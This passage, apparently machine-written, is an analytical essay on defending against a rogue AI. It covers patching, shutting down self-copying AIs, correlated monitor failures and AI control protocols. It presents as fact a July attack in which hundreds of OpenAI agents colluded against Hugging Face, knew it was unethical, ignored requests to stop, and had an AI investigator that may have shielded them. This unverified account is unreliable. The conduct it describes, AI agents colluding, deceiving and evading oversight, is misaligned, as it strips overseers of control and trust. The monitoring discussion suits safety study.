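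Defense against a rogue AI requires both developing fixes for software flaws and installing them. The AI Cyber Challenge had encouraging results in finding and fixing flaws, where one good team can help everyone. Installation depends on every firm, because those that don't install a fix can put the others at risk. If 95% of 100,000 firms install one promptly, the rogue AI can still use the computers of the remaining 5,000 to attack the rest. In July, OpenAI's agents launched their attack on Hugging Face from a poorly secured application that belonged to a customer of another cloud company.

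Murphy and Stone point out that companies rarely pay the full cost their security failures impose on others, so they have little reason to spend enough on prevention. Governments could change this by setting security requirements or making careless firms pay for the damage.

The rogue AI might also divide its enemies, as Qin did, by offering one of them something valuable in return for being left alone. A government might try to capture the AI and use it, or suspect that a rival had sent it. Allies are therefore an advantage when one defender's work protects everyone, but not when everyone has to act.

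### Striking back at something that can copy itself

A rogue AI expelled from one company's network can still operate elsewhere, like an invader driven out of one province. To end the threat, defenders have to stop every running copy, cancel the passwords and accounts it could use to return, and rebuild any machine where it may have left a way back in. They also have to secure the model's weights, the file of numbers that anyone could use to start it again.

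OpenAI could do most of this in July because the agents were running on its own systems. It stopped the tests, then encrypted the main model's weights and locked them away. Neither company has reported that the agents copied the weights elsewhere. If they had done so, or had been running on an open model that thousands of people had downloaded, no single company could have shut them down.

The fight against Conficker shows that a counterstroke can keep attackers from using many copies of a program even if the copies remain. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Each day the infected machines checked a new list of web addresses for instructions. A coalition of companies, researchers and internet registries worked out how the worm generated the list and blocked the addresses in advance. The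 worm's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the coalition blocked most of those too. This largely kept the creators from using their network, but millions of computers were still infected two years later because their owners hadn't cleaned them.

The defenders in 2009 faced a program that changed only when its developers released a new version. A capable AI could change its own methods as soon as defenders blocked one. It could also do its damage early if it predicted that defenders would shut it down.

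Finding every copy of a rogue AI is hard even with excellent detection. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each of 100 copies, independently, they have only a 37% chance of finding all of them. They may not need to find them all if the survivors are too few to grow again. A counterstroke is therefore strong while the rogue AI runs on computers someone else controls. After it has copied itself widely, the defenders can probably only keep it small.

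### When the defenders' AIs fail together

All of this treats every defender's AI as part of the defense. Clausewitz makes a similar assumption about the inhabitants of an invaded country. In Book VII, Chapter 2, he allows that they may help an attacker if they favor him over their own army, but treats this as an exception. The French found such a population in Spain in 1823. Defenders who rely on AI have to consider whether their own systems might miss the rogue or even help it.

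In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "correlated automation failure", in which society comes to depend on many AI systems and some of them fail during a crisis, making others fail too, until people can no longer regain control. The danger is greatest if the systems resemble each other.

AI models resemble each other to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Ordinary security software can have the same problem. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

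Suppose each of *n* monitoring systems has a chance *m* of missing the rogue, and there is also a chance *c* that a shared flaw makes all of them miss it. The chance that nobody notices is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*^*n*

With *m* = 10% and *c* = 5%, one monitor misses the rogue 14.5% of the time, two miss it about 6% of the time, and ten thousand still miss it 5% of the time. Adding monitors of a second kind, whose shared flaw is equally likely but independent of the first, would cut this to about 0.25%. After the first few monitors, defenders gain far more from adding different kinds than from adding more of the same kind.

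It would be worse for the defenders if their AIs joined the rogue than if they had to switch those AIs off. Suppose the defenders have 100 times the rogue's capability. Switching off a tenth of their systems would still leave them with 90 times as much, but if that tenth joined the rogue, the ratio would fall to 90 to 11, or about eight to one.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are the best evidence that AIs might do this. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were exchanging messages well before the attack joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help all of them cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI thinks this behavior began with training that taught models to work together.

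These agents had similar tasks and similar reasons to cheat, though, and none abandoned a defensive role to help the others. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that an AI assigned to protect a network would side with an intruder. They also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

The investigation is more worrying for defenders. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining, and it once failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule it out.

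Defenders can test whether an AI monitor is covering for other copies of itself. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, describes how to use one copy of an untrusted model to check another's work. The defenders secretly mix in examples of sabotage that they wrote themselves. If the monitor lets real sabotage through to protect the other copy but can't tell it from the planted examples, it will let some of those through too, and the defenders can catch it. The method depends on convincing fakes, which are harder to write when the monitor is more capable than the people testing it.

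Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different designs, training and information. Hugging Face did something like this by accident when it analyzed the attack with a model from an unrelated developer. But Kim and colleagues found that the best models are becoming more alike. If that continues, defenders may have to accept weaker models to get real variety.

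### The case against counting on good AIs

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, doubts that good AIs would reliably stop a bad one. In *Reasoning through Arguments against Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2024), he argues that an attacker who prepares a pathogen in secret has a head start, which the defenders wouldn't recover by having many more AIs.

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) think attackers will benefit first in computer security as well, because AI makes attacks cheap while defense stays expensive. They accept that the same tools may eventually give more organizations access to good security. Their position is compatible with Buterin's view, which depends on defenders getting strong AI and using it in time.

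People close to the Hugging Face attack drew opposite conclusions from it. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the company's CEO, thinks the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe is close to zero. He considers open models part of the answer to AI's risks, though his business also depends on them. One of the attack's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

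Delangue is right that Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, and the company's recovery shows that a prepared defender can beat hundreds of agents. But the intruders had done little lasting damage, and the company had time to find them and rebuild. LeCun's argument is most convincing for attacks like this one, and much less so when the first successful attack can't be undone or when most of the defenders' AIs share the flaw that made the rogue dangerous.
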